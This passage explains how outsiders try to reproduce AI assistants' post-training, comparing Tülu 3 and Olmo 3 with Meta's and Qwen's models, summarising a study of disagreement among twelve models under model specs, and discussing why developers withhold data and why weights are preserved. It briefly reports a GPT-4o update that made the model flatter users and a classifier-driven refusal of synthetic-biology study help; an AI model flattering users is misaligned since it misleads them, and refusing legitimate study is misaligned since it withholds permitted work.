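Tülu 3 was a more direct test of whether outsiders could match a company's post-training. Lambert and colleagues started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 that Meta had released and did all the post-training themselves. Meta had also released its own finished assistants, so anyone can compare the two sets of models, which were built from the same base weights.

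The Tülu team sampled answers from their own fine-tuned model and from other language models, then had a language model judge them instead of buying human comparisons. They released the data, the code and the checkpoint from every stage for their models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

Olmo 3's base training is also open, and its method for making comparisons is even simpler. For the version that reasons at length before answering, Ettinger and colleagues gave each of 200,000 prompts to two Qwen 3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion. They recorded the larger model's answer as the better one without checking it, then trained Olmo on these pairs using DPO.

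The contrast between the answers mattered more than their quality. Olmo got worse when the team used the larger Qwen model's answers as extra demonstrations, but improved when they paired the same kind of answers with bad ones from a weak Qwen model. Olmo learns from whatever separates the two models' answers, which is mostly ability. It may also pick up some of the larger model's manner, which nobody chose on the basis of human preferences.

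Olmo 3's final training stage used about 100,000 prompts. Programs checked the answers to prompts involving mathematics, code and precise instructions, and a Qwen 3 model scored general chat answers from 0 to 1. The team dropped the KL penalty and reports that this did not cause over-optimisation. Training on a mixture of tasks probably helped, since training only on precise instructions had lowered general chat scores.

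The table compares the largest Olmo reasoning model with Qwen 3 32B, and Tülu 3 70B with Meta's assistant. The two projects used different test settings, so scores should only be compared within each pair. AlpacaEval measures how often a language-model judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed reference model, adjusted for answer length.

| Test | Tülu 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
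|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts) | 46.5 | 46.4 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 83.1 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 88.0 | 89.5 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| MATH | 63.0 | 56.4 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.2 | 88.0 | 93.8 | 86.5 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 49.8 | 33.4 | 69.1 | 75.6 |
| Safety | 88.3 | 76.5 | 83.6 | 69.0 |

Both projects succeeded by the usual standard. Tülu 3 70B averaged 76.2 across its 12 tests, compared with 74.1 for Meta's assistant and 75.3 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time. The 405-billion-parameter version averaged 80.7, compared with 81.6 for GPT-4o. Ettinger and colleagues describe Olmo as narrowing the gap to Qwen 3 while using about a sixth as many training tokens. The gap was still wide on some harder tests, such as logic puzzles, where Olmo scored 80.1 and Qwen 88.3.

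### Equal scores from different assistants

Tülu 3 70B's lead over Meta's assistant comes entirely from AlpacaEval and the safety tests. It averaged 0.3 points lower on the other ten tests. The two models have the same base weights and roughly the same knowledge, but Tülu scored 16.4 points higher on AlpacaEval, which tests how a model answers, and 11.8 points higher on the safety tests, which partly measure when it refuses. Between the 8-billion-parameter versions, the gap was 10.3 points on both.

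The Tülu team wanted higher scores, so these differences are not failures. But a team trying to rebuild Meta's assistant would count any difference, higher or lower, as an error. The Tülu team also chose these tests to guide its work, which gave Tülu 3 an advantage on them that Meta's model lacked.

The random seed adds to the uncertainty. At the end of supervised fine-tuning, three seeds gave the 70-billion-parameter model average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and the team kept the best. That 2.6-point range is larger than the finished model's lead over Meta's. The 8-billion-parameter model varied less, with all five seeds scoring between 59.8 and 60.1.

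The length of training also affects the assistant's manner. Ettinger and colleagues first released their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued to 2,300. The longer run raised the score on IFBench, a second test of following precise instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1, and the safety score from 68.8 to 83.6, but it lowered the AlpacaEval score from 74.2 to 69.1. The team stopped there because it ran out of computing power while the scores were still improving, so a slightly larger budget would have produced a different assistant.

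The Allen Institute published enough about Olmo 3 that somebody else could rerun its training from beginning to end. The final training of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which would cost roughly $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That excludes the longer reinforcement learning run. After improving its software, the team repeated the reinforcement learning for the 7-billion-parameter version in 6 days instead of 15 and reached similar scores.

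Olmo's openness has one gap that money can't close, because other companies' models wrote much of its data. Its demonstrations contain reasoning from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and from DeepSeek R1, and the team used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 for smaller parts of the work. An outsider can reuse the stored text, but generating new text in the same way requires the same models, and OpenAI could stop offering its own. The training data for all these models are also private. Ettinger and colleagues removed examples that named other developers or whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values, but they could filter out only what they thought to look for.

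### Why a specification does not settle behaviour

OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, a long document of rules and examples for how its models should behave. Anthropic published a detailed constitution for Claude in January 2026. These documents might seem to be what an outsider needs most, since a team could train any capable base model to follow them.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, tested how much model specs leave open. They began with 3,307 values, such as diplomatic cooperation, that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had language models write requests in which an assistant could not fully serve both. They also produced versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. This gave more than 410,000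 scenarios, of which they kept about 300,000 that were sufficiently varied.

Twelve models answered, five each from OpenAI and Anthropic and one each from Google and xAI. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it) and placed every answer on it. The disagreement on a scenario x was the larger of two standard deviations:

D(x) = max(SD of scores for value 1, SD of scores for value 2)

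The researchers counted a disagreement as high when D was at least 1.5. A standard deviation cannot exceed half the range, so at least two models must then differ by 3 or more points, and 3 points is the distance from neutral to one end of the scale. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000.

Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Claude models usually explained their refusals, while OpenAI's o3 was much more likely to refuse flatly. Values such as business effectiveness varied more by individual model than by company.

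Different companies have different rules, so these contrasts alone don't show that a specification leaves much open to interpretation. The five OpenAI models provide better evidence because they were all supposed to follow the same document, the Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues gave it to three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and had them decide by majority whether each answer complied. In the table, an answer fails if the verdict was "non-compliant" or "ambiguous".

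| Sample of 1,000 scenarios | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

If all five models give very different answers and all fail, there may be no answer that satisfies every rule. In one case, a request for information had a plausible research use and a possible harmful one. Answering broke the safety rules, and refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions.

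The cases where every model passed are just as important for a rebuild. In one, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun at home, and the judges accepted every refusal, though some models suggested legal ways to stay safe and others offered nothing. An outside team could follow the document perfectly and still be unable to tell which of these assistants OpenAI had trained.

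The judges also applied the same rules differently. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. When a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, one OpenAI model supplied it. The o3 judge accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. Two companies that trained on the same document with different judges would therefore reward different answers.

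The design probably exaggerates how often this happens in ordinary use, because every scenario set two values against each other. Claude models also wrote about two thirds of the scenarios and scored all the answers. The researchers checked the OpenAI models against the April 2025 Model Spec, but GPT-4o first came out almost a year earlier, so some of its failures may reflect rules that did not exist when OpenAI trained it. These limitations don't affect the self-defence example, in which the answers differed even though they complied with the rules.

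Zhang and colleagues discuss SpecEval, an earlier project that audited models against their own developers' specifications one principle at a time. They argue that many failures come from conflicts between principles, which such an audit could miss.

### Why developers keep the ingredients private

Human comparisons are expensive, and a company that published them would let competitors use them for free. According to Lambert, data vendors' standard contracts also often forbid customers to release the data they buy, and this condition can be in the fine print.

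Privacy is a strong reason to withhold real conversations, because people tell assistants about their health, their families and their employers. Removing names does not always hide who wrote a message. Researchers can ask for permission instead, and for part of Olmo's search data the team used prompts that users had agreed to release. But users who agree may not be typical.

Tülu 3 provides some evidence for the worry about misuse. When Lambert and colleagues left the safety examples out of the demonstrations, the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while the average of its other 11 scores fell by only about 0.6 points. Anyone with the base weights and the published demonstrations could leave out the same examples and get an assistant that is nearly as capable but refuses far less. For a much more powerful model, that would be a serious argument against releasing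 the weights.

These reasons apply to some items on the list more than others. Instructions to annotators contain no user data, and OpenAI released its InstructGPT guidelines in 2022 without obvious harm. A developer could also report how many comparisons it used, who made them, and how much behaviour varied between random seeds. Competition is the main reason to keep such facts secret, since rivals would learn from them which methods work.

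### The saved weights as the only full record

If a company deleted an assistant's weights, it could not train the same assistant again from its own records. A rerun would use a new random seed, and it might depend on annotators who have left or an earlier model that no longer exists. The original weights also reflect choices and accidents that nobody wrote down.

Storing a model's weights is easy compared with reproducing them. At two bytes per weight, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. OpenAI still had the previous version's weights, so it could reverse the GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users.

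An assistant's behaviour can also depend on parts outside the saved model. Users who asked Claude 4 Opus for help studying synthetic biology could get a refusal that Claude 4 Sonnet did not give. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a separate classifier that Anthropic ran alongside Opus to block dangerous biological requests. To restore an assistant as people knew it, a company would have to keep such filters, the system prompt and the sampling settings as well as the model.

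Many users care about particular versions of a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many people protested that the newer model was colder or that they had lost a companion. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly because some users are attached to particular models and because old models are useful for research. The promise makes it possible to bring a model back but doesn't oblige Anthropic to keep it available, so researchers who tested a withdrawn model can't repeat their tests unless the company gives them access. Olmo 3's weights can be downloaded, so researchers can run the same model for as long as they keep the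 file.
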